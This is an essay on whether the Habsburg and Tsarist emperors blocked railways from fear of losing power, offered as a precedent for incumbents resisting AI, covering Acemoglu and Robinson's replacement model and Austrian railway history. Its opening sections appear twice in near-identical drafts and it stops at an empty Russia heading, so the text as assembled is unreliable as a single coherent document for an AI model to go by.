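# Tsarist and Habsburg resistance to railways as a precedent for incumbents stalling AI

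## Why a ruler might block a technology that would enrich his country

In the nineteenth century the Austrian and Russian empires industrialised more slowly than Britain, and by the end of the century they were far behind Germany too. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put much of the blame on the emperors Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia. They argue that both men held back factories and railways because they feared they would lose power in an industrial economy. If they are right, the two empires are a precedent for how incumbents may respond to a technology that might displace them. An incumbent here is any person or group that already holds power or a protected position. Governments, licensed professions and dominant companies may now be in that position with advanced AI.

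Growth would bring a ruler more tax revenue if the tax rate stayed the same, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the institutions that make a country grow also move income and power from some people to others, so a dictator may end up with less of both. Their example is Joseph Mobutu, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997 and liked to rent a Concorde from Air France. They think he could not have bought one by letting his country prosper.

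Both empires entered the railway age as absolute monarchies. No national parliament could check Francis, who reigned from 1792 to 1835, and Nicholas, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, appointed every minister himself. Lords in both empires lived off the unpaid labour of peasants. In Russia at least half the population could not leave the land, and serfs owed their lords three days' work a week. Both rulers also had revolution on their minds. The French had overthrown their monarchy in the years after 1789, and Nicholas took the throne in December 1825 in the middle of an attempted coup by army officers, the Decembrists. (Economists often write "Austria-Hungary" for the Habsburg lands throughout the century, although the state took that name only in 1867.)

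Chapter 8 of *Why Nations Fail* claims that the rulers of both empires "actively blocked" industrial technology and the railways that would have helped to spread it. Blocking here means using power to prevent or delay a technology that others would adopt, and Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish it from mere misrule. In the Kingdom of Kongo, on their account, farmers would not buy ploughs because the king could seize whatever they grew. In Spain the economy had declined so far that the crown had no need to stop industry. Francis I of Austria, by contrast, refused a northern railway that bankers were ready to finance, and Egor Kankrin, finance minister to Nicholas I of Russia, turned down numerous bids to build lines.

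Acemoglu and Robinson's broader thesis is that countries prosper under "inclusive" institutions, which give most people a reason and a chance to invest and invent, and stay poor under "extractive" ones, which serve a narrow elite. In *Rents and Economic Development* (2019), they add that elites choose inefficient institutions partly to "solidify the political power of elites", which makes those institutions harder to reform than if only money were at stake. The two emperors' resistance to railways is meant as an example of this.

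### Losing money and losing power

Creative destruction is Joseph Schumpeter's term for growth in which new technologies and firms displace old ones. It can create economic losers, who lose income to the new technology, as hand-knitters do when somebody invents a knitting machine, and political losers, who lose power. Landed aristocrats in 1800 stood to be both, because factories would draw labour off their estates, push wages up and land rents down, and the growing towns would then challenge the aristocrats' hold on government.

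Acemoglu and Robinson think the fear of losing power does more damage than the fear of losing income, mainly because the people who fear losing power are able to act on it. English machine-breakers burned down the house of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle, but mechanisation went ahead anyway. A monarch's opposition is harder to overcome. When William Lee showed Elizabeth I the knitting frame he had finished in 1589, she refused him a patent, saying the machine would ruin her poor subjects by taking away their work. Acemoglu and Robinson write that she really feared for her own position, since idle knitters might rebel. They may well be right, but this is their inference, as her recorded words are about unemployment. In the railway cases, too, there is a gap between what a ruler said and the motive that later writers gave him.

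Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, give a better argument for treating fear of losing power as the main motive. If a group strong enough to block a technology expected to stay as strong afterwards, it could let the technology in and use its power to take a share of the proceeds. On this view, a purely economic loss should not worry a ruler much so long as he keeps the throne. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Britain's landed aristocracy, which kept its political power and went along with industrialisation even though this hurt land values.

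A ruler may block a railway that would add more to national income than he stands to lose, because he cannot count on being compensated. In principle, some payment would leave everyone better off, and economists ordinarily expect people to find it, an argument usually called the Coase theorem. But the ruler has to let the railway in before he is paid, and he may lose the throne in the meantime. The people who promised him a pension would then hold power, and he could not make them pay. If he keeps his power, nobody can rely on his promises either. *Why Nations Fail* gives the example of the king of Kongo, who might have announced the end of slavery, but nothing would have stopped him from changing his mind while he still commanded five hundred musketeers.

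### The model

Acemoglu and Robinson circulated a mathematical version of this argument in a 2002 working paper and published it in 2006. Its central idea is the political replacement effect, a ruler's reluctance to allow an innovation that makes him more likely to be replaced. They adapted the name from an older point by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does because part of his gain replaces profits he already had.

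In each period of the model, the ruler first decides whether to adopt a new technology. The cost of replacing him is then set at random, and the citizens, who can see it, keep him or throw him out. Whoever ends up in power collects the taxes. A new ruler always adopts the technology, since he makes his choice after the contest for power is over.

Three quantities drive the result:

- α is the factor by which the technology multiplies output. It is greater than 1, and adoption itself costs nothing.
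- μ is the ruler's entrenchment, the average cost of replacing him once he has adopted the technology, measured against output.
- γ describes how much of his protection the innovation removes. If he refuses it, the average cost of replacing him is γμ, with γ at least 1. A γ of 2 means that innovation halves his protection.

The actual cost of replacing a ruler can be up to one half above or below the average. It is negative when the ruler is so bad that removing him is itself a gain.

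If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens would gain nothing extra from a successor, so they remove him only if the cost of doing so is negative. His chance of staying is ½ + μ. If he has refused, removing him also brings them the technology, which is worth α − 1, so they will accept a cost up to that amount. His chance of staying is then ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both chances are limited to between 0 and 1.

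The ruler cares about his chance of staying and about how much there is to tax if he does. Adopting is worth α(½ + μ) to him, and blocking is worth ½ + γμ − (α − 1). As long as neither chance has hit its limit, he blocks when

γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ.

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and halves his protection (γ = 2).

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | His choice |
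|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.90 | blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

In the middle row, the ruler has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if he blocks the technology and a 75 per cent chance if he adopts it. A tenth more revenue does not make up for the added risk. With no entrenchment, his subjects are quite likely to remove him anyway, and blocking a better technology would give them another reason, so he adopts it to survive. When entrenchment (μ) is 0.5, nothing can remove him, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. With these numbers, he blocks when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

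The paper's new result was that rulers innovate both when they face fierce competition and when they are fully secure. The rulers who block a technology are in between, strong enough to stop it but still afraid of what it would do to them. *Why Nations Fail* makes the same point about secure rulers without the algebra. General Park, who took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, felt safe enough to promote growth and did so very actively.

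The size of the gain also matters. If α rises from 1.1 to 1.15 in the middle row, the ruler switches from blocking to adopting, which is then worth 0.8625 against 0.85 for blocking. A bigger gain increases both the revenue he would collect if he adopts and his subjects' anger if he refuses. In this model, a ruler is therefore most likely to block technologies that bring modest benefits but upset the political order. Blocking is always a loss for society, because a planner who cared only about total output would always adopt.

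This argument depends on γ being well above 1, meaning that adoption substantially erodes a ruler's protection. If it had no such effect, he would always adopt. Acemoglu and Robinson offer three reasons why it might. New technology can enrich his rivals, as industry enriched the bourgeoisie, and they can spend the money on contesting power. It can also make his army less useful. A ruler who knows which provinces are restless can station his troops there, but after an economic upheaval he no longer knows where trouble will start and has to spread them thinly. They think this reason fits Russia and Austria, where the fear was of workers in new industrial districts. Their third reason is that a ruler who has survived this long is probably well suited to existing conditions and may be less suited to new ones.

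I find the last idea persuasive in general and nearly impossible to test on a particular emperor.

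## Why a ruler might block a technology that would enrich his country

In the nineteenth century the Austrian and Russian empires industrialised more slowly than Britain, and by 1913 they were far behind Germany too. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put much of the blame on two emperors, Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia. They argue that both men held back factories and railways because they feared losing power in an industrial economy. If this is right, the two empires are a precedent for incumbents (people or groups that already hold power or a protected position) who face a technology that might displace them. Governments, licensed professions and dominant companies may now be in that position with advanced AI.

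A dictator may lose both income and power if his country grows, even though the same tax rate would then bring in more money. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the institutions that make a country grow also move income and power from some people to others. They give the example of Joseph Mobutu, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997 and liked to rent a Concorde from Air France. They think he could not have bought one even if he had let his country prosper.

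Both empires entered the railway age as absolute monarchies. No national parliament could check Francis, who reigned from 1792 to 1835, and Nicholas, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, appointed every minister himself. Lords in both empires lived off the unpaid labour of peasants. In Russia at least half the population could not leave the land, and serfs owed their lords three days' work a week. Both rulers also had revolution on their minds. The French had overthrown their monarchy in the years after 1789, and Nicholas took the throne in December 1825 in the middle of an attempted coup by army officers, the Decembrists. (Economists often write "Austria-Hungary" for the Habsburg lands throughout the century, although the state took that name only in 1867.)

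Chapter 8 of *Why Nations Fail* argues that the rulers of both empires "actively blocked" industrial technology and the railways that would have helped to spread it. Blocking means using power to prevent or delay a technology that others would adopt. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish it from mere misrule. In the Kingdom of Kongo, on their account, farmers would not buy ploughs because the king could seize whatever they grew. In Spain, the economy had declined so far that the crown had no need to stop industry. In the Habsburg Empire, by contrast, Francis refused a northern railway, and in Russia, Nicholas's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, turned down numerous bids to build lines.

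Acemoglu and Robinson hold that countries prosper under "inclusive" institutions, which give most people a reason and a chance to invest and invent, and stay poor under "extractive" ones, which serve a narrow elite. In *Rents and Economic Development* (2019), they add that elites choose inefficient institutions partly to "solidify the political power of elites", which makes reform harder than if only money were at stake. They cite the two emperors' resistance to railways as an example.

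### Losing money and losing power

Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for growth in which new technologies and firms displace old ones. Its economic losers lose income, as hand-knitters do when somebody invents a knitting machine, and its political losers lose power. Landed aristocrats in 1800 stood to lose both. Factories would draw labour off their estates, raise wages and lower land rents, and the growing towns would then challenge the aristocrats' hold on government.

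Acemoglu and Robinson think the fear of losing power does more damage than the fear of losing a livelihood, mainly because the people who have power to lose can act on that fear. English machine-breakers burned down the house of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle, and mechanisation went ahead anyway. A monarch's opposition is harder to overcome. When William Lee showed Elizabeth I the knitting frame he had finished in 1589, she refused him a patent, saying the machine would ruin her poor subjects by taking away their work. Acemoglu and Robinson write that she really feared for her own position, since idle knitters might rebel. They may well be right, but this is their inference, and her recorded words are about unemployment. The railway cases show the same gap between what a ruler said and the motive that later writers gave him.

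In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that fear of losing power explains a ruler's resistance to new technology better than fear of losing income. A group strong enough to stop a technology, if it expected to stay as strong afterwards, could let the technology in and use its power to take a share of the proceeds. On this view, a purely economic loss should not worry a ruler much, so long as he keeps the throne. They point to Britain's landed aristocracy, which kept its political power and went along with industrialisation even though it hurt land values.

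A ruler might block a railway that would enrich his country because he can't rely on the winners to compensate him. If the railway adds more to national income than he stands to lose, some payment would leave everyone better off, and economists ordinarily expect people to find it (the Coase theorem). But the ruler has to let the railway in first, and by the time the payment is due he may have lost the throne. The people who promised him a pension would then hold power, and he would have no means of making them pay. If he keeps his power, nobody can rely on his promises either. *Why Nations Fail* gives the example of the king of Kongo, who might have announced the end of slavery, but with five hundred musketeers still under his command, nothing would have stopped him from changing his mind.

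### The model

Acemoglu and Robinson circulated a mathematical version of this argument as a working paper in 2002 and published it in 2006. They call its central idea the political replacement effect, meaning a ruler's reluctance to allow an innovation that makes him more likely to be replaced. The name adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's earlier point that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the monopolist's new profits replace profits he already had.

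In each period of the model, the ruler first decides whether to adopt a new technology. A random draw then determines how much the citizens would lose by replacing him, and once they see the result, they either keep him or replace him. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because he chooses after the contest for power is over. Whoever is in power at the end of the period collects the taxes.

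The result depends on these quantities:

- α is the factor by which the technology multiplies output. It is greater than 1, and adoption itself costs nothing.
- μ is the ruler's entrenchment, the average cost of replacing him once he has adopted the technology, relative to output.
- γ describes how much of his protection the innovation removes. If he refuses it, the average cost of replacing him is γμ, with γ at least 1. A γ of 2 means that innovation halves his protection.

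The actual cost of replacing a ruler can be up to one half above or below its average. It can be negative if the ruler is so bad that removing him is itself a gain.

If the ruler has adopted the technology, a successor would offer the citizens nothing extra, so they remove him only if the cost of doing so is negative. His chance of staying is then ½ + μ. If he has refused it, removing him also brings them the technology, which is worth α − 1, so they will accept a cost up to that amount. His chance of staying is then ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both chances are bounded between 0 and 1.

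The ruler cares about his chance of staying and about how much there is to tax if he does. Adopting is worth α(½ + μ) to him, and blocking is worth ½ + γμ − (α − 1). As long as neither chance has hit its limit, he blocks when

γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ.

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and halves his protection (γ = 2).

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | His choice |
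|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.90 | blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

When the ruler's entrenchment, μ, is 0.25, he has a 90 per cent chance of staying in power if he blocks the technology and a 75 per cent chance if he adopts it. Adopting it would raise his revenue by a tenth, which is not enough to make up for the added risk. With no entrenchment, his subjects are quite likely to remove him anyway, and blocking the technology would give them another reason, so he adopts it to stay in power. At 0.5 nothing can dislodge him, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. With these numbers, he blocks when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

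Rulers innovate when they face fierce competition or when they are fully secure. A ruler is most likely to block a technology when he is strong enough to stop it but fears it would weaken him. *Why Nations Fail* gives General Park as an example of a secure ruler. He took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, felt safe enough to promote growth, and did so very actively.

The ruler's choice also depends on the size of the gain. If α rises from 1.1 to 1.15 at μ = 0.25, he adopts instead of blocking, because adopting is now worth 0.8625 to him and blocking 0.85. A bigger gain raises the revenue he would collect and gives his subjects more reason to remove him if he refuses. In this model, he is therefore most likely to block technologies that bring modest benefits but upset the political order. Blocking is always a loss for society, because a planner who cared only about total output would always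 adopt.

This argument requires γ to be well above 1. If adopting a technology did not affect a ruler's protection, he would always adopt it. Acemoglu and Robinson offer several reasons why adoption might erode that protection. New technology can enrich his rivals, as industry enriched the bourgeoisie, and they can use the money to contest power. It can also make his army less useful. A ruler who knows which provinces are restless can station his troops there, but after an economic upheaval he can't predict where unrest will start and has to spread them thinly. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explanation fits Russia and Austria, where rulers feared workers in new industrial districts. Their other reason is that a ruler who has survived this long is probably well suited to current conditions and may be less suited to new ones. This last reason is persuasive in general but nearly impossible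 to test on a particular emperor.

The model's weak point is μ, its measure of how entrenched a ruler is. Nobody has measured this for Francis or Nicholas, and Acemoglu and Robinson place countries on the scale through readings of history that they themselves call "necessarily speculative". They put the United States at the low end, Britain and (after about 1850) Germany at the high end, and Russia and Austria in between. But Francis held power for forty-three years and Nicholas for thirty, and both died on the throne. One could as easily call them secure, and the model would then predict railways. Britain's aristocrats, supposedly secure, had to concede parliamentary reform in 1832. A defender can fairly reply that the danger a ruler perceived is what matters, and that the Decembrists had given Nicholas good reason to perceive some. But historians can then check the theory only against evidence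 of what the emperors feared.

### Rents and foreign threats

So far the ruler's only income has been taxes, which rise with output. Political rents, written R, are the income and privileges that come from holding power, such as a share in what lords extract from serfs. In the model, a new technology such as a railway does not increase these rents, but the ruler loses them all if he loses the throne, so they make him more inclined to block it. With α still at 1.1, γ still at 2 and μ set at 0.15, a ruler who has only taxes narrowly prefers to adopt, because adopting is worth 0.715 to him and blocking 0.70. He blocks if his political rents are worth more than 30 per cent of his taxes.

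Acemoglu and Robinson think rents were high in both empires, because lords had unfree labour to exploit and because land is easy for a new regime to confiscate. A skilled workforce makes blocking less likely, since it raises what industry can earn. In this version of the model, blocking can also end by itself. Technology advances slowly even under hostile rulers, because each new ruler adopts some of it on taking power, and the taxes a ruler could collect may eventually outweigh the old rents.

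A foreign threat can change a ruler's decision faster, because a poorer country is easier to invade and an invader would remove him from power just as a revolution would. If the ruler who blocks at μ = 0.25 had a 20 per cent chance of being conquered by a hostile neighbour when he blocks and a 12 per cent chance when he adopts, blocking would be worth 0.72 and adopting 0.726, so he would adopt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Russia turned to building railways after its defeat in the Crimean War, and why Japan began its industrial drive after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

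Japan's new government also broke the power of the great lords, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and wrote a constitution that kept the oligarchy in control. These measures in effect lowered γ, and Japan industrialized without the industrialists replacing its rulers. The model leaves out this option because it fixes γ in advance and lets the ruler only accept or refuse the technology.

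### When the gap opened

If blocking made the two empires backward, much of the damage should appear during the blocking. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrialisation per head, with Britain in 1900 set at 100, and *The Political Economy of Industrialization* (Shchukin, 2026) reproduces his figures.

| | 1830 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 9 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 8 | 11 | 32 |
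| Russia | 7 | 8 | 20 |

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were nearly level in 1830. By 1860 Germany led Austria-Hungary by 4 points and Russia by 7, and by 1913 it led them by 53 and 65. Most of the gap opened after the resistance had ended. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves date that end to the revolution of 1848 in Austria and the Crimean War in Russia. The same is true in proportional terms. Germany's level rose from 1.4 times Austria-Hungary's in 1860 to 2.7 times in 1913, and from 1.9 times Russia's to more than 4 times.

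In the 2002 version of their paper, Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that both empires industrialised rapidly once the political barriers fell, and took this as a sign that the barriers had mattered. On Bairoch's figures, Austria-Hungary's growth rose from about 1 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860 to about 2 per cent a year from then to 1913. But Germany's rate also roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent. Russia's rate rose about fourfold, which fits their case better, but the index uses whole numbers, so rounding could greatly distort a step from 7 to 8.

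One can still reasonably argue that the effects of lost decades compound, or that serfdom did harm that outlasted it. But these arguments are about institutions in general, and they give the refused railways a fairly small role.

### A reason to build railways out of fear

Vladimir Shchukin, an economist in Prague, accepts that Francis and Nicholas restrained railway building. He wants to explain why landed elites came to support industry, including railways, in the second half of the nineteenth century, while they were still in power.

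In Shchukin's model, a landowner holds power and decides how much to spend on public works such as railways. A capitalist then decides whether to try to overthrow him. If the revolt succeeds, the workers take over with probability q and nationalise the capitalist's property. Otherwise the capitalist takes power and gains the rewards of office, m. Railways raise the capitalist's income from capital, r, and so raise what he would lose to the workers. He rebels only while (1 − q)m is greater than qr. If office is worth 10 to him and the workers have a one in four chance of taking over, he no longer rebels once his income reaches 30. If their chance is one in two, an income of 10 is enough to deter him.

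The landowner therefore builds just enough railway to make revolution too risky for the capitalist, if holding office is worth the expense. That expense includes the land rent he loses as labourers leave for the factories. A landowner who faces almost no political risk invests nothing, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Robinson's secure ruler does.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who pays for the technology and who profits from it. Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler taxes the whole economy and gets the technology for free, so once he feels safe, he gains by adopting it. Shchukin's landowner pays for the railway and loses rent because of it, so only fear makes it worthwhile for him. It is unclear which of them an emperor resembles, since Nicholas collected taxes and his family also owned whole villages of serfs.

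Fear of revolution has opposite effects in the two models. In Shchukin's, a greater danger from the workers makes railways more attractive to the landowner, because he needs to spend less to keep the capitalist loyal. A quotation in which an emperor worries about revolution is therefore compatible with either blocking railways or building them. But Shchukin simplifies his task by holding q fixed, so that building railways never makes a workers' revolution more likely in his model, which is the danger Acemoglu and Robinson believe Francis and Nicholas saw.

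## Austria: the refused railway and the permitted one

Francis I restricted industry well before anyone asked him for a railway. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson write that he banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and banned imports of machinery until 1811. They think he feared that factories would gather poor workers in the capital, where they might support his opponents. The factory ban applied only to Vienna, which seems to support this explanation.

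But his government was encouraging industry at the same time. In November 1801 the court decreed that Franz Josef von Gerstner, a Prague mathematician, should found a technical institute there. Gerstner wanted to train managers who could judge new inventions and introduce them into factories (Strach, *Geschichte der Eisenbahnen der Oesterreichisch-Ungarischen Monarchie*, 1898). In 1809 the government made freedom of trade the legal basis of its commercial policy (Klein, *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich*, 1964). In 1816 it set up a commission for commerce under Philipp von Stahl, who promoted industry with the help of Anton von Krauss, an economic liberal. Acemoglu and Robinson's two bans date from the first half of the emperor's long reign and are a poor guide to his later policy.

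### A railway for salt

Acemoglu and Robinson also write that the empire's first railway had to use horses because the government would not grant a concession for steam, but the dates make this very unlikely.

Bohemia has no salt, so traders brought it over the hills from the Austrian Alps. In 1807 Gerstner proposed a railway to link the Moldau with the Danube, in place of a canal that people had been discussing for centuries. War stopped the plan. Stahl revived it in 1821 by asking Gerstner's son, Franz Anton, to take it up, and then helped him visit England. The younger Gerstner applied for a concession, which Austrians called a privilege, in December 1823, and Francis granted it for fifty years on 7 September 1824. Francis could hardly have refused a concession for a steam railway at that date, because the first public railway to use steam locomotives, the Stockton and Darlington, opened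 a year later, and Stephenson's *Rocket* first ran in 1829.

The privilege, which Strach prints in full, allowed Gerstner to carry all kinds of goods in his own wagons and did not specify whether horses or engines should pull them.

Gerstner went back to England in the winter of 1826–27, saw what the Stephensons had achieved, and told his shareholders that December that steam was necessary. He had designed the line with gentle slopes and no curve tighter than about 190 metres in radius, but it was costing far too much. The shareholders had raised the budget to 1.2 million gulden in 1826, and by the end of 1828 they had spent more than 920,000 on less than half of the line. Gerstner's assistant, Matthias Schönerer, who was about 21, persuaded them to give up steam and finish the railway cheaply, with steeper slopes and curves as tight as 19 metres, and Gerstner resigned.

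The company opened the full line from Budweis to Linz, about 130 kilometres, on 1 August 1832. Swittalek confirms in *Frühe Bahnen der K. u. K. Monarchie* that Schönerer's section could never take locomotives. Acemoglu and Robinson are therefore right that the bends kept steam locomotives off the line, but the shareholders chose those bends to save money.

The state helped the company with relief from land tax and, from April 1829, a six-year contract to carry salt. The fiercest opposition came from carters, innkeepers and landowners, and one of Gerstner's agents received several death threats. Francis rode on the line with the empress in July 1832.

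Unlike this privilege, the one for the later northern railway expressly covered passengers as well as goods. A defender of the blocking thesis could reasonably suggest that Francis minded moving people but not salt. However, a state foundry built passenger coaches for the Budweis line as early as 1827, and nobody seems to have objected.

### The northern railway

In 1829 Franz Xaver Riepl, a professor of mineralogy at Vienna's Polytechnic Institute, drew up a much bolder plan for a railway from Galicia, in the empire's north-east, through Vienna to the Adriatic at Trieste. He then shortened it to about 455 kilometres, from Vienna to the salt works at Bochnia, near Kraków. Salomon Rothschild, head of the family's bank in Vienna, took up the plan in 1830 and paid for Riepl to study railways in England.

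Swittalek writes that Rothschild sought a concession that same year and that Francis, whom he describes as extremely conservative, turned it down. Strach is vaguer. He reports that Heinrich Sichrovsky, one of the project's organisers, made the first attempts to get a privilege and failed, but he gives no date and does not mention a decision by the emperor. He adds that influential people in Vienna thought railways were a passing fashion and did not want a larger trial. (The Rothschild Archive dates the concession to 1832, which must be a mistake, since the privilege itself bears the date 4 March 1836.)

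It seems safe to say that Rothschild's side asked for permission while Francis was alive and did not get it. The reason is much harder to establish. *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an article on a website about Habsburg history, says the emperor refused because he saw a danger to absolutism and the monarchy, but it cites no evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Francis, who supposedly wanted nothing to do with the railway "lest the revolution might come into the country".

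This quotation comes from an article on Austrian transport and industry that the historian Jerome Blum published in 1943, 108 years after Francis died, so Blum was repeating someone else's report. The quotation may be accurate, but without a record from the 1830s it is hearsay, and weak evidence of a motive.

Strach's account of how the northern railway began contains no such remark. He writes that he is leaving out the familiar stories about why Austria supposedly needed no railways, because people had so often exaggerated them. His silence proves little, since Austria's railway officials published the book for the jubilee of Francis's grandson, Franz Joseph, and had good reason to be tactful. But his comment does show that exaggerated stories about early opposition to railways were circulating by 1898.

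One of those stories appears in Constant von Wurzbach's biographical dictionary, and Klein retells it. Shortly before Emperor Francis died, Riepl told him that there was a way to bring the monarchy's most distant peoples to the walls of the capital. Francis asked what it was, and Riepl answered, "Railways." Wurzbach wondered what would have become of this naive enthusiast without Rothschild's backing. The joke works only if readers in 1874, when Wurzbach published it, assumed that the prospect would alarm Francis. But Francis doesn't mention revolution in the story, and Wurzbach was writing some forty years later.

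Klein believes that Francis was sympathetic to Riepl's plan, but the only source he cites for this part of the story is Wurzbach, whose anecdote, if anything, suggests the opposite. So there is no good source for that view of the emperor either.

Fear of revolution remains a plausible motive. In 1830 the French overthrew another king, and that November Russia's Polish subjects revolted just across the border from Galicia. Strach also says unsettled politics delayed the project. But doubts about the technology would have been reasonable too. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to link two large cities by steam, opened only in September 1830. Riepl probably had a salt railway like the Budweis line in mind at first, and in about 1834 the promoters were still asking Schönerer whether to use horses or steam. So if Francis did refuse them in 1830, their proposal may have been for a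 horse-drawn railway.

The emperor's family did not share one view of industry either. His brother Johann wrote in 1825 that railways would overtake waterways for bulk transport. In 1829 another brother, Archduke Rudolf, the archbishop of Olmütz, followed Riepl's advice and founded an ironworks at Witkowitz that later made rails.

### After Francis

Francis died on 2 March 1835. Rothschild's bank applied again on 15 April and had a favourable answer by 21 November. After some bargaining over compensation for the postal service, the new emperor, Ferdinand I, signed the privilege on 4 March 1836.

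This timing is better evidence against Francis than the quotation is. If the promoters waited for him to die and then applied within six weeks, they presumably thought he was the obstacle. But other things had also changed. By 1835 English railways had proved successful, and Riepl and Sichrovsky had been to England and Belgium and chosen locomotives.

Acemoglu and Robinson write in their 2002 paper that policy stayed the same after 1835 under Prince Metternich, the minister who dominated Ferdinand's government. That is hard to reconcile with a fifty-year privilege for a railway across half the empire. Klein names Metternich as the project's patron. Metternich had a reason to support it, because he had negotiated a large state loan with the Rothschilds in 1820, which brought Salomon to Vienna, according to the Rothschild Archive. Klein gives no separate evidence for the patronage, so I would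 not rely on it heavily. The privilege alone shows that the government had changed its railway policy, whatever Metternich thought of railways.

Even with permission, the railway might not have been built. Investors offered about 27.5 million gulden for a line that the promoters expected to cost 11.4 million, but by October 1836 the directors were arguing about whether it would ever pay. They asked the shareholders to choose between building it and dissolving the company, and the shareholders voted 76 to 3 to build it.

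In November 1837 the company ran its first steam trains, on 13 kilometres of track outside Vienna. On one trip a locomotive from Stephenson's works pulled 164 passengers to Deutsch-Wagram in 26 minutes. Regular service from Vienna began in January 1838. Germany's first steam railway, from Nuremberg to Fürth, had opened in December 1835, so Austria was about two years behind.

The line reached Brno, the largest city in Moravia, in July 1839. In *Into an Uncertain Future*, Bryant (2009) describes crowds watching the trains arrive and state officials hosting Rothschild and his engineers. He also cites an 1839 essay by Jan Purkyně, who called railways an unavoidable necessity for Europe in its title. Bryant notes the apparent paradox of a politically conservative state promoting new technology.

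This is less of a paradox if officials thought they could control how people used the trains. To travel from Vienna to Brno, a passenger at first needed two passes and confirmation that the police had no objection. Before the train reached its destination, gendarmes boarded to check everyone's papers. Some years later, the builders of Vienna's East Station had to keep it low so that guns in the nearby Arsenal could fire over it into the city during an uprising. Like Japan's new constitution, these measures reduced the political risk of a technology without keeping it out.

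### The state starts building

In the early 1840s the government went from permitting railways to building them. Karl von Kübeck, who ran the imperial treasury from 1840, proposed that the state build the main lines and leave the branches to private companies. Ferdinand approved his plan in December 1841, and construction began the following autumn. One set of lines ran north through Prague towards Saxony and another south towards Trieste.

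The historian Karl Bachinger, whose figures Bryant cites, gives the length of track in 1846:

| | Kilometres of track, 1846 |
|---|---|
| England | 3,773 |
| Germany | 3,245 |
| France | 1,459 |
| Austria | 1,367 |
| Belgium | 609 |

In 1846, eleven years after Francis died, Austria had less than half as much track as Germany but nearly as much as France. The revolution of 1848 was still two years away, so Acemoglu and Robinson date the end of the resistance several years too late, at least for railways.

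The revolution did speed up one line. The southern route still had a gap at the Semmering, a mountain pass almost 1,000 metres high. The engineer Carl von Ghega had designed a railway over it, but his plans had gone unused for about four years. In 1848 the government needed work for the unemployed and wanted rebellious workers out of Vienna. Ghega's project was the only one ready to start, so the government approved it within days. As many as 20,000 people worked on it at a time, and passenger trains began crossing the pass in July 1854.

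Here a government built a railway out of fear of revolution, as Shchukin's landowner does, but it wanted to create jobs rather than win the capitalists' loyalty. Railways had also become useful for suppressing revolts. In 1849, Russian troops travelled part of the way by rail to fight the Hungarians.

The state's building programme ran into financial rather than political trouble. In 1854 the government was so short of funds that it began selling its lines to private companies.

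### What the refusal cost

Economic historians disagree about how much the Habsburg state harmed the economy before 1848. Alexander Gerschenkron, in a passage that Acemoglu and Robinson quote, wrote that the state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution" and so became an obstacle to development. Blum, Nachum Gross and Herman Freudenberger also put much of the blame on the government. Serfdom, guilds, internal customs borders and the early bans on factories and machines support their view.

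David Good, in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984), and John Komlos, in *The Habsburg Monarchy as a Customs Union* (1983), found that industry was already growing steadily in the decades before 1848. In their accounts, the revolution that year did not release a blocked economy. Komlos also argued that two reforms of the period, freeing the peasants and abolishing the customs border with Hungary, affected growth less than historians had supposed.

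If Good and Komlos are right, Francis did not stop industrialisation. He could still have slowed it, because an economy that grew steadily might have grown faster under a better government. But the empire's mountains and shortage of good waterways also slowed it, as did the wars with France, which wrecked the empire's finances so badly that in 1811 the government cut the value of its paper money to a fifth. In any case, most of the gap with Germany opened after 1860, according to Bairoch's figures.

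The promoters' 1836 forecast gives a rough idea of what was at stake. They expected the northern railway to carry 1.14 million hundredweight of freight a year, about 64,000 tonnes, or under 2 kilograms for each of the empire's roughly 35 million people. The forecast mentioned coal only in passing and was much too low. Klein reports that freight traffic grew beyond all expectations. Yet even ten times as much freight would have been a small share of what the empire produced and moved.

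An earlier start would also have been slow. Witkowitz fired its first modern iron furnaces only in 1830, and when the railway company ordered rails several years later, Austrian ironworks still could not make enough of them or match English quality. The company ran over budget after reaching Brno and did not reach Oderberg, on the Prussian border, until 1847, eleven years after it received its privilege.

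The strongest argument that the refusal did wider harm is that refusals also discourage people who never apply. A banker who sees Rothschild turned away may not draw up a plan, and mines and factories that would have depended on the line don't get built. This could matter much more than the lost freight, but the history of a single railway isn't enough to measure it. The evidence supports a delay of about five years to one important line, probably because of the emperor. Anyone who argues that this delay helped cause Austria's backwardness still has to show what else it held up.

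## Russia: a tsar who built a railway against his ministers' advice

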